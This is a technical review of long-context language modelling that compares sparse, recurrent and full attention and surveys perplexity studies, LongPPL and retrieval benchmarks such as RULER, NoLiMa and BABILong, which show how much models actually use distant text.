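The speedups are smaller than the savings in computation. At a million tokens, MiniMax Sparse Attention reduced operations 28.4-fold, but on H800 GPUs it was 14.2 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 7.6 times as fast in decoding. NSA's attention step ran up to 9.0 times as fast at 64,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues estimated its 11.6-fold decoding speedup from the amount of data read and did not measure it.

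### Recurrent models and transformers with the same training

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens. At each size, the transformers and the recurrent models had the same number of layers, width and training data. The setup slightly favoured the recurrent models because they got more training steps and, at the smaller sizes, longer training texts.

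In the main retrieval test, ordinary sentences giving five people's birth years are scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model has to give the first person's year. These results are for three 8-billion-parameter models. All three have Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, and the two recurrent models also have an improved output gate.

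| Model | Perplexity, WikiText | 13 standard benchmarks | Questions about short passages | Birth year, 2,000 tokens of other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.19 | 67.7 | 64.8 | Above 97 |
| Gated linear attention | 9.22 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.20 | 68.2 | 62.1 | 68.2 |

Perplexity is practically the same. The recurrent models do slightly better on the standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge stored in the weights, but they miss about a third of the birth years. Without any background text, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of background text, the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models scored 95% to 98%, and the worst small recurrent model scored 72.5%.

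The counting argument can't explain these failures, because five names and years need only a tiny part of a state with 33.6 million numbers. Allen-Zhu suggests that the difficulty lies in learning. Because the question comes last, a recurrent model has to learn to preserve the birth years while it processes other text, whereas a transformer keeps every token anyway. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* reports a similar difference. After ordinary training, the softmax model had learned to copy from its context, but a representative linear-attention model did not do so reliably.

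The delta rule, which should help a recurrent state replace old entries cleanly, gave no consistent advantage. With 2,000 tokens of background text, Gated DeltaNet, which uses the rule, scored 54.9% at 3 billion parameters, while plain gated linear attention scored 71.4%. At 8 billion, Gated DeltaNet was slightly ahead.

Needle tests didn't detect the weakness. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet models found every hidden number in one such test at 8,000 tokens, twice their training length. A recurrent model can learn to preserve an artificial sentence about a "magic number" because it stands out from the surrounding text, unlike a birth year in a biography. For the same reason, the perfect passkey scores of Titans and Infini-attention may not be good evidence of general recall.

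*Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) assigns some tokens to softmax attention and the rest to linear attention within the same layer. In small models, this combination was better at retrieval than full attention, while several forms of sparse attention performed about the same as full attention.

### What released models use

Many recent open-weight models combine several mechanisms. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) describes a broad move away from using full attention in every layer, because the computation it requires grows quickly with the length of the text. The remaining full-attention layers become more important because they carry most of the long-range information.

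| Model | Design |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and 4, gpt-oss | Sliding windows, with full attention in some layers |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated DeltaNet with attention |
| Falcon-H1 | Mamba2 with attention |
| MiniMax-M2 | Full attention in all 62 layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | Learned selection of blocks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Compressed cache, with learned selection in some layers |

MiniMax-Text-01 combined linear and full attention and seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2 because it had found no variant that needed less compute and reliably matched full attention in reasoning, coding and agent tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* also gives two practical reasons: linear attention was sensitive to low-precision storage, and software for it lacked built-in support for reusing the cache of a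 shared prompt.

MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3. Lai and colleagues explain that agent tasks now require attention over hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, and full attention takes too much compute at that length. Sparse attention still uses softmax over ordinary keys and values, so the company could reuse most of its existing software and hardware.

DeepSeek gives similar reasons for V4. Long chains of reasoning and long agent tasks produce more text than full attention can handle efficiently. At a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The cache is about 2% the size of an ordinary one with eight key-value heads. These figures compare different models, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost through compression.

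Models usually combine recurrent layers with attention because recurrent layers are efficient and attention is accurate. Allen-Zhu proposes different roles for them. In his earlier experiments, linear models with Canon layers stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers, so the recurrent layers may be better at storing knowledge, while attention is needed to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. He has not yet tested this directly in a combined model.

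## Does distant text improve the prediction of the next word?

A recurrent state can hold information from any earlier word, but a model may make little use of it. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested LSTMs by cutting or altering the earlier text at test time and measuring how much worse the predictions became.

Perplexity was just 1% higher when the model was given only the latest 150 tokens of a newspaper article, or the latest 250 of a Wikipedia article, than when it was given all the earlier text. The figure of about 200 words comes from these two results. Changing the model's size or training settings changed its perplexity but not this distance, which did vary with the kind of word. Text more than 50 tokens back did not improve the prediction of common words, while predicting rare words took more than 200 tokens of context. Ten tokens were enough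 for determiners such as "the".

Khandelwal and colleagues then shuffled all the text before the latest 50 tokens, and the loss barely changed. Replacing that text with random passages raised the loss. The LSTMs therefore used information about which words had appeared, but not about their order. If "Marie hid the letter in Lyon" appeared 200 words earlier, such a model might favour words related to letters or Lyon without retaining who hid what.

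### Routing and local transformers on PG-19

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports similar tests on transformers that could read 8,192 tokens. The main model was the 490-million-parameter Routing Transformer. Most of its attention is local, but some heads in the top two layers sort queries and keys into clusters, and each query attends to the keys in its own cluster, near or far. For comparison, Sun and colleagues replaced these heads with local ones. The resulting Local Transformer has 256-token windows, so its 22 layers can relay information across about 5,000 tokens at most.

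Sun and colleagues tested the Routing Transformer and the Local Transformer on 220,000 tokens from the validation books in PG-19. Each model predicted ten tokens at a time near the end of a long passage, and the researchers varied how much of the preceding text it received. Average perplexity stopped falling at about 2,000 tokens of preceding text for the Routing Transformer and about 1,000 for the Local Transformer. The Routing Transformer was better by roughly the same margin at every length, so a large part of its advantage came from nearby text.

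Some kinds of token did benefit from a longer context:

| Tokens to predict | Effect of going beyond 2,000 tokens (Routing Transformer) |
|---|---|
| All | None overall |
| The most common tenth of the vocabulary | None |
| Rarer tokens, about 9% of the total | Perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 at 5,000 tokens, then rose again |
| Later pieces of a split word, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero" | Some improvement up to 5,000 tokens |
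| Tokens that last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back, about 10% of the total | Steady improvement up to 8,000 tokens |

In a few cases the model did slightly more than copy. The novel *Keith of the Border* has the heading "Chapter V" 2,300 tokens after "Chapter IV". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, which means its probability fell more than 22,000-fold. The model had evidently learned to continue the chapter numbering from a heading much further back than the text that affected its average perplexity.

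Perplexity kept improving up to about 5,000 tokens of context for fiction and for continuous works, but not for magazines, textbooks and collections. Sun and colleagues classified 49 books, 31 of them as discontinuous, so the overall average mostly reflects books whose earlier pages have less bearing on later ones.

They also altered the distant text while leaving at least the latest 2,000 tokens intact. Replacing up to 6,000 earlier tokens with text from another book had no notable effect on overall perplexity, and shuffling them lowered it slightly. But both changes worsened the prediction of tokens that the model could copy only from the distant text, and by almost the same amount, with perplexities of 172 after shuffling and 174 after replacement. Shuffling keeps the earlier occurrence of a word but changes the words around it, so the model probably relied on those surrounding words to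 find it.

Distant text did not help the models predict longer sequences. When Sun and colleagues planted an exact copy of the upcoming passage in the earlier text, both models predicted the passage very well if the copy was within the latest 512 tokens. A copy more than 2,000 tokens back made no difference. In another test, the models had to pick the true next 128 tokens from six passages of the same book. Across 7,000 examples, context beyond 2,000 tokens did not improve accuracy, and the two models did about equally badly.

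### Which tokens a larger memory helped

Wu and colleagues measured their Memorizing Transformer's loss on every token of a randomly chosen maths paper of 22,000 tokens, first with a memory of 8,192 tokens and then with one of 32,000. Once the text no longer fit in the smaller memory, the larger one lowered the loss on average, but most of the improvement came from a small percentage of tokens that gained a great deal. Some predictions got worse, possibly because the extra candidates pushed a relevant token out of the best matches.

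The memory most improved the prediction of rare words, such as proper names, references, citations and function names, when their previous use was too far back for the local window. In formal proofs, Wu and colleagues found that when the model predicted the name of a lemma called "markov_inequality", it retrieved a token from the lemma's statement, about 21,600 tokens earlier. They checked ten predictions of lemma names by hand, and in eight the model had retrieved the body of the right lemma, which is far more specific than picking up the general topic. Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and retrieving a definition doesn't prove that it changed the prediction.

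The two studies agree on which tokens benefit, as Wu and colleagues themselves note. They differ on how much this matters overall, and several things could explain the difference:

- **Data.** Novels reuse names from much earlier less often than proofs, code and maths papers do. On PG-19, which both groups used, a memory of 8,192 tokens hardly helped Wu and colleagues' strongest Transformer-XL either.
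- **Models.** The Routing Transformer could read at most 8,192 tokens. Wu and colleagues' memories held up to 65,000 in the tests on books, and the larger memory did lower perplexity there.
- **Retrieval.** A query in the Routing Transformer attends to everything in its cluster, which leaves more room for distraction than the Memorizing Transformer's 32 best matches.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Sun and colleagues found that the order of distant words had little effect on predictions for PG-19, and Wu and colleagues cited this as a reason to leave position information out of the memory.

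### How an average can mislead

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a memory lowers the loss on 20 of them by 1 nat each. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The other 980 predictions stay the same. The average loss falls by $0.02\times1=0.02$, and the perplexity becomes

$$\text{new perplexity}=\text{old perplexity}\times e^{-0.02}\approx0.98\times\text{old perplexity}$$

Perplexity falls by only 2%, from 10 to 9.8, even though each of the 20 tokens is now 2.7 times as probable. If those tokens are the names and numbers a reader would ask about, the memory has made a large practical difference.

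A model without a memory could achieve the same 2% by using nearby text better, making every token about 2% more probable. If the memory raised the loss on each of the other 980 tokens by 0.0204 nats, perplexity would not change. A flat average, like that of the Routing Transformer, can therefore include better predictions for some tokens and worse predictions for others.

Perplexity can also fall for reasons other than useful distant content. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B random sequences of tokens. Perplexity fell as the context grew, at a rate comparable to that for real text, although no token depended on earlier ones. A longer sample presumably helps the model identify the kind of sequence it is processing.

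Comparisons between models have the same problem. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), lower perplexity goes with better task performance on short texts, but the connection is much weaker on long texts. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* offers one possible explanation, that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information.

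### LongPPL: scoring the tokens that depend on distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested this explanation on a task of finding one line in a long list. Most words in the answer repeated the question. Perplexity on those words had almost no relation to accuracy, while perplexity on the requested number correlated closely with it.

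Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a reference model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. It predicts each token twice, once with the full text and once with only the latest $K$ tokens. The long-short difference is

$$\text{LSD}(x_t)=\ln p(x_t\mid\text{full text})-\ln p(x_t\mid\text{latest }K\text{ tokens})$$

With $K=4{,}096$, a token counts as a key token if this difference is above 2 and its log probability with the full text is above −2. In other words, the full text must make the token at least 7.4 times as probable and raise its probability to at least 13.5%. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict anyway. Some invented cases show how the rule works:

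| Probability, latest 4,096 tokens | Probability, full text | LSD | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 2.6 | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | 0.4 | No, nearby text was nearly enough |
| 0.01% | 1% | 4.6 | No, still too improbable |

LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone. In US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2. Fang and colleagues computed both measures on 50 such reports for a range of models and compared them with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. If a measure works, lower perplexity should go with higher scores, which gives a correlation near −1:

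| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The reference model in this test had 72 billion parameters, but Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well. Using each model to select its own key tokens did not work. A model that can't use distant text would find few tokens that depend on it, so the score would leave out its failures. Any reference model still causes a weaker form of this problem, because LongPPL leaves out connections to distant text that the reference model misses.

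LongPPL also needs documents with enough key tokens. When Qiao and colleagues used it to compare hybrid models, its estimates sometimes rose to extreme values on texts with fewer than ten key tokens, so they skipped those texts.

The same comparison can guide training. Fang and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a maximum of 5. They trained Llama-2-7B on books for 200 steps with this weighted loss and with the ordinary one. Accuracy on LongEval was 46% with the weighted loss and 24% with the ordinary loss, and the RULER scores were 49.7 and 42.7. LongBench improved by only 1.3 points, and the extra predictions added about 80% to the computation. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, compared several weightings of this kind and also found that unequal weights help. The model that supplies the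 short-context predictions can be much smaller than the model being trained.

### Larger models keep improving beyond 2,000 tokens

The plateau at 2,000 tokens did not persist in larger models. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on six books from PG-19. As the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, the average loss fell by 0.085 to 0.108 nats, which corresponds to 8% to 10% lower perplexity. These are the results for one of the models, Yi-6B:

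| Context doubled from | Tokens predicted better | Tokens predicted worse | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52.6% | 43.7% | 0.027 |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 43.8% | 0.023 |
| 8,000 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 0.018 |
| 16,000 | 45.8% | 39.8% | 0.013 |
| 32,000 | 39.8% | 35.4% | 0.009 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a large share of tokens benefit from distant text, but the percentages they report are weak evidence of how many tokens depend on it. The percentages include every improvement, however small, and nearly as many predictions got worse. Even changes unrelated to the content of the added text would improve many predictions by chance.

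Prediction improved most for nouns and adjectives, and usually more for the first token of a word than for later ones. It also tended to improve more when the added text contained the five-token phrase that the token completed, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. This again suggests that distant text helps predict names and recurring phrases.

Hu and colleagues found that with more context, the models became more confident even when their top guess was wrong, and suggest this as another possible reason for the falling loss. However, unjustified confidence raises the average loss, so this could explain a fall only if the models had been underconfident with the shorter context.

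Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurements to about 131,000 tokens. They used two Llama-3.1 models and two Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on 500 books and 500 scientific documents. At fixed places in each document, they measured the loss on the next 32 tokens with more and more of the preceding text. The loss fell with every doubling and showed no plateau. The size of the gain followed a power law:

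$$\text{gain from doubling a context of length }C\;\propto\;C^{-\eta},\qquad \eta\approx0.27\text{ to }0.38$$

With $\eta=0.3$, each doubling therefore lowers the loss by about a fifth less than the one before, and requires twice as many additional tokens. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers the loss by about an eighth as much as going from 64 to 128.

These results are compatible with the finding that most individual predictions need little text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted correctly and confidently from the full context, and looked for the shortest context from which the models could still do so. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases. But a token whose probability rises from 60% after 96 tokens to 90% after 7,000 counts as needing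 only 96, even though the extra text lowers its loss. The study also excluded every token that the models failed to predict, including any that depended on distant text they couldn't use. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the whole probability distribution to stay similar, the models needed more context.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that as context grew longer, a growing share of tokens became almost certain and uncertainty about the rest declined slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty, which means the improvement didn't come only from a few tokens. The contexts were at most about 4,000 tokens long, so the balance may be different at greater distances.

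### Word order and type of text

Newer evidence also suggests that the order of distant text matters more than it did for LSTMs. Barenholtz measured how much each additional stretch of context improved prediction, then subtracted the improvement from the same words in scrambled order. In ten collections of text and speech, the remaining benefit per token was roughly proportional to 1/distance, up to about 1,000 tokens. The tokens 100 to 1,000 places back therefore contributed about as much in total as those 10 to 100 places back. However, he scrambled the nearby text too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distant word order.

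Lufkin and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing the context into chunks and shuffling all except the latest, keeping the words within each chunk in order. This made the context less useful for predicting what followed, even with chunks of 2,400 tokens, where the effect was smallest. Sun and colleagues had found no such harm from a more drastic change, shuffling individual tokens more than 2,000 tokens back. The newer models are at least 16 times as large as the Routing Transformer, so they may be better at using the order of events or arguments.

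How much distant text helps depends on the kind of text. In Scheibner and colleagues' tests, the loss on web pages and Wikipedia was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, while on poetry it seemed to level off. Lufkin and colleagues' power law holds for books and scientific documents but not for code or formal proofs. In code, each doubling of the context gave roughly the same gain up to about 1,000 bytes, after which the gains shrank. In proofs written for Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, the gain per doubling was largest at a few hundred bytes.

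## Do models use distant text to answer questions?

A model can predict the next word better with a longer context and still fail to answer a question about something 100,000 tokens back. Researchers therefore test directly whether models use distant text, by asking questions whose answers are in known parts of a long text.

### The main tests

These example items follow the pattern of each test. The NoLiMa item is real and the others are invented.

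| Test | In the long text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Needle or passkey | "The code for the Vermeer is 4071926", among unrelated essays | What is the code for the Vermeer? |
| RULER, several needles | Codes for twenty paintings | What are the codes for the Vermeer and the Monet? |
| RULER, tracing | A = 52 and, much later, B = A and C = B | Which variables equal 52? |
| RULER, counting | A long list of words, some repeated often | Which words are the most frequent? |
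| BABILong | "Marie took the letter" and later "Marie went to the barn", inside a novel | Where is the letter? |
| NoLiMa | A remark that Stuart has been vegan for years, inside a novel | Which character cannot eat brandade? |
| Whole book | A novel | Is it true that Marie burned the letter before Paul arrived? |
| Code repository | All the files of a program | Which of these four functions sets the default currency? |

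A simple needle test shows only that a model can find a marked string. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) objects that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text. Recent long-context models get nearly perfect scores on the test, according to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026).

RULER makes the search harder. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's models, lists four variants of RULER's needle task: a single needle, one needle among several similar ones, several values for one key, and several keys in one question. The last two require the model to find every relevant passage. RULER also has a tracing task, which requires following a chain, and counting tasks, which can't be solved from any single passage.

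BABILong scatters the short facts of an older reasoning test through book text. The model must find the relevant facts and combine them, for example by following an object from place to place or by counting.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) noted in *NOLIMA* that in earlier needle tests a model could match the words of the question with those of the needle. Their test, NoLiMa, removes the shared words. In one example, the needle says that Stuart is vegan, and the question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish of salt cod. To answer, a model must know both what brandade contains and what vegans avoid. An easier, "one-hop" version asks who can't eat fish. In the paper's results, GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most other models did much worse.

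Tests on whole documents are closer to ordinary use. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, people who had read a novel wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on documents, long conversations and code repositories. AA-LCR has 100 questions on sets of reports that average about 100,000 tokens. One question requires ranking industries by consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. Such questions require several pieces of evidence, but it is harder to tell which parts of the text an answer depended on.

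### Reading everything or searching first

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave these tests to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both now have successors. In one condition, the model received the long text in its prompt. In the other, the text was in files, which the model searched for words and read in short extracts, with at most 16,000 tokens in context (48,000 for the single needle). The files are also a kind of external memory, but they hold plain text instead of hidden states. The table gives percentages.

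| Test | Tokens of text | Opus, prompt | Opus, search | GPT, prompt | GPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 16,000–500,000 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 256,000 and 500,000 | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 64,000–1 million | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| Counting-Stars, exact match | 4,000–128,000 | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| AA-LCR | About 100,000 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
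| LongBench v2 | 8,000–2 million words | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |

The large gaps in the first three rows are poor evidence about attention. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, so neither length of RULER text fits. GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of just over a million, but its BABILong prompts averaged only about 126,000 tokens. If the 550 questions were spread evenly over the five lengths, the average should have been at least 250,000. The model evidently didn't process all of the longer texts, because the software either shortened them or rejected some of them.

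The AA-LCR texts do fit in the context window, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on them with or without searching. Opus 4.5 scored 19 points higher when it searched, but it also wrote about 3,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 500 when it didn't search. Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

In Counting-Stars, a model must list 32 marked numbers scattered through a text. This is the cleanest comparison of answering with and without search, because the texts fit in both context windows and the models wrote less when they searched. Searching still raised the share of perfect answers by 16 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, word search suits this task unusually well because it can list every marked line mechanically.

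A model can miss information in its context window that a much narrower search finds. *UNREAL* (2026), which uses a single model for both retrieval and reading, reports a similar result on LOFT, another long-context benchmark. Its model did better reading only selected passages than reading everything, at every number of passages tested.

### Where attention goes

Oskin examined how unmodified models retrieve information. He recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from four novels, each 2,048 tokens long, and grouped the attention by the kind of token that received it.

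About 60% of all attention went to sinks, the tokens on which heads put their unused attention. The remaining 40% was divided as follows:

| Destination | Share of the attention not on sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and similar tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Repeated words and what followed them, quotation marks, numbers, sentence starts | 11.7% |

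Distant content words were the largest single category of attention for 490 heads, but few heads specialise. The typical head's largest category held only 23% of its attention outside the sinks.

Oskin then looked for heads whose attention helps predict the next token. He tested a rule that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that a group of heads attends to most, and predicts whatever followed it there. For example, after "to pay the", the heads attend to the "the" in an earlier "to tell the coach", and the model continues with "coach". He chose 16 heads using one half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads were chosen both times, all in layers 15 to 22 of 32.

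Adding the rule to a basic word-counting predictor raised agreement with the model's own top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the latest occurrence instead, without using attention, raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the heads select an occurrence better than recency does. They also do more than match repeated phrases. When the heads were right and a search for the longest matching phrase was wrong, the occurrence they selected usually had a different word before it.

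In these measurements, "far" means only 65 or more tokens away, within passages of 2,048 tokens. When the model found a needle in a text of 128,000 tokens, its attention to the distant text peaked in layer 15, where the group of copying heads begins. This links the heads to long documents and fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that hybrid models retrieve planted facts in their middle layers. However, Oskin didn't switch off any of these heads, so the evidence that they do the retrieving is indirect.

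### Exact words and descriptions

If distant lookup works by copying from an earlier occurrence of a word, a question that only describes the thing should be much harder. Oskin tested this with full attention over the whole document. He hid a seven-digit code introduced by a particular word, along with three decoy codes in the same format, and asked for the code either by that word or by a description that shared no content word with the passage. The figures are percentages of correct codes:

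| Question and distance to the passage | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95 | 89 | 99 |
| Description, 3,000 tokens | 72 | 60 | 98 |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63 | 44 | 84 |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | – | 17 | 75 |
| Description, 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7–11 | 9–16 | 0 |
| Exact word, 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 89 | 94 | 94 |

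(The ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example.)

All three models could connect a description with a passage about a thousand tokens back. At the longest distance they almost never could, though they still found the passage when given its exact word. In Oskin's example, a model asked about "the pet" doesn't find a distant passage about a cat. The larger model kept this ability over a longer distance, but we don't know at what distance it was lost because there are no measurements between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens.

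Distance only partly explains the low scores. Every model scored below 25%, the score expected from finding all four codes and picking one at random. The decoys may therefore have drawn the models away from the right passage. Oskin also moved the passage's stored keys and values to a position just over 8,000 tokens back. Mistral-7B then found the code by its word in 24 of 25 cases, up from 20, but still found it by its description in only one.

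With full attention, asking the model to name the described thing first raised the number of correct codes out of 81 from 9 to 56 for Mistral-7B and from 13 to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B. Given the correct name, Llama-3.1-8B found the code in all 59 cases. The name puts the exact word near the end of the text, and the model can then use that word to find the distant code.

### Do larger and newer models have the same weakness?

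Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) gave NoLiMa questions to a range of larger models in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, with texts of up to a million characters, or about 240,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to two-hop questions like the one about brandade. The first figure in each pair is the score when the model was asked only for the answer, and the second is the score when it was also asked for the numbers of the supporting lines.

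| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 94 | 94 / 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 / 69 | 81 / 94 | 69 / 100 | 81 / 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94 | 88 / 81 | 75 / 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 / 100 | 81 / 88 | 38 / 50 | Too long |

Each figure comes from 16 questions, so one answer changes it by about six percentage points. Still, accuracy clearly doesn't collapse for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash at 500,000 characters, which is close to the 128,000 tokens at which Oskin's 70-billion-parameter model found nothing. His result doesn't hold for all models, but it isn't limited to small or old ones. Sonnet 4.5 lost more than half its accuracy. When asked only for the answer, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from 2026 with a million-token window, fell from 63% at 10,000 characters to 25% at a million.

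Small models show the weakness at much shorter lengths. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text and 4.0% with 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, it fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same range. Adjusting the position encoding to the question raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 4.0% to 8.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.2% to 29.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

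Two differences make it hard to say why GPT-5 succeeds. The NoLiMa texts had no decoys written in the same form as the needle, which makes them easier than Oskin's. GPT-5 can also reason before it answers, so it may first work out that brandade contains fish and that the text probably mentions a vegan, and then search for that word. Banerjee and colleagues found that asking for up to three sentences of reasoning, instead of line numbers, raised accuracy on two-hop questions for every model they compared. The gain averaged 27 points and ranged from 6 for GPT-5 to 69 for GPT-OSS-120B. This pattern is what we would expect if GPT-5 already reasons without being asked, and it agrees with Oskin's results from naming first.

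Reasoning doesn't always help, though. Oskin tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason at length. With full attention, it named the described thing in 66 of 81 cases but gave the right code in only 43. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right code in more cases with the short instruction to name the thing first.

### Controls for long-range use

A correct answer about a long text can come from somewhere other than the distant passage. Four controls rule out most of the alternatives.

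One baseline gives the model only the end of the document. In Oskin's needle tests at 32,000 tokens, a model with a local window of about 8,000 tokens found 18 of 100 single codes, because some happened to fall inside the window. At 128,000 tokens it found none. A fair comparison also needs a window as large as the total text the model can attend to with its memory. Oskin's system attends to about 25,000 tokens, and a model with a plain window of that size found 11 codes at 128,000 tokens.

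One control is to ask the questions without the text, since the model may already know the answer or guess it from four options. This control matters more for questions about a famous novel than for questions about an invented code. Changing facts in the text also helps show whether the model is relying on prior knowledge. Klett and Ahle replaced true answers in Wikipedia articles with false ones. Banerjee and colleagues inserted statements that contradict common knowledge, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, and asked questions that depended on them. Average accuracy was 69%, compared with 76% when the inserted fact was true.

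Their citation results show that models can answer correctly without citing the lines that support the answer. In these tests, the text stated both facts needed for the answer, for example that Stuart is vegan and that brandade is made with fish. Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the person in 65% of cases and the line about the dish in only 21%. It could answer without the second line if it already knew that brandade is made with fish. When the inserted facts were true, the models gave the right answer 76% of the time on average, but they both answered correctly and cited the right lines only 50% of the time.

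If a model still answers correctly after the relevant passage is removed, it didn't need the passage. Oskin let Mistral-7B attend to the passage while it processed the question, then hid the passage just before the model wrote the digits of each code. The model got none of 16 codes right, compared with all 16 when the passage stayed visible, so it was copying from the stored passage as it wrote the answer.

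One way to test whether distance matters is to move the relevant passage within a text of fixed length and see whether accuracy changes. This doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of the total amount of text, so Modarressi and colleagues also looked at needles (the passages to be found) in the last 2,000 tokens. On the harder questions, accuracy still fell as the text before the needles grew, so a long text can lower accuracy even when the answer is close by. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) likewise found that accuracy falls with length even if the model retrieves the evidence perfectly.

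### A memory and full attention against the same baseline

Subtracting the score of the recent text alone changes how the RULER results look. These are scores for Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, with Oskin's word-indexed memory and with full attention:

| RULER task | Local window alone | Gain from the memory | Gain from full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle, first variant | 2.0 | +98.0 | +98.0 |
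| Tracing variables | 14.2 | +47.8 | +68.0 |
| Questions, first set | 20.0 | +21.0 | +40.0 |
| Questions, second set | 31.0 | +7.0 | +6.0 |
| Most frequent words | 77.7 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

On the frequent-words task, the model did slightly better with only the last 8,000 tokens than with the whole text. A word that is common throughout the text is also common at the end, so a good score on this task isn't evidence that the model uses distant text. The second set of questions provides only a little evidence that it does. On the first set, the model gained about half as much from distant text with the memory as with full attention. This gap is larger than the overall RULER scores suggest, since those were almost equal.

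The memory also fell behind on descriptions, even when the model named the thing first so that the index could look up the name:

| Correct codes out of 81 | Oskin's memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens, description | 36 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens, exact word | 70 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens, description | 50–51 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens, exact word | 73 | 79 |

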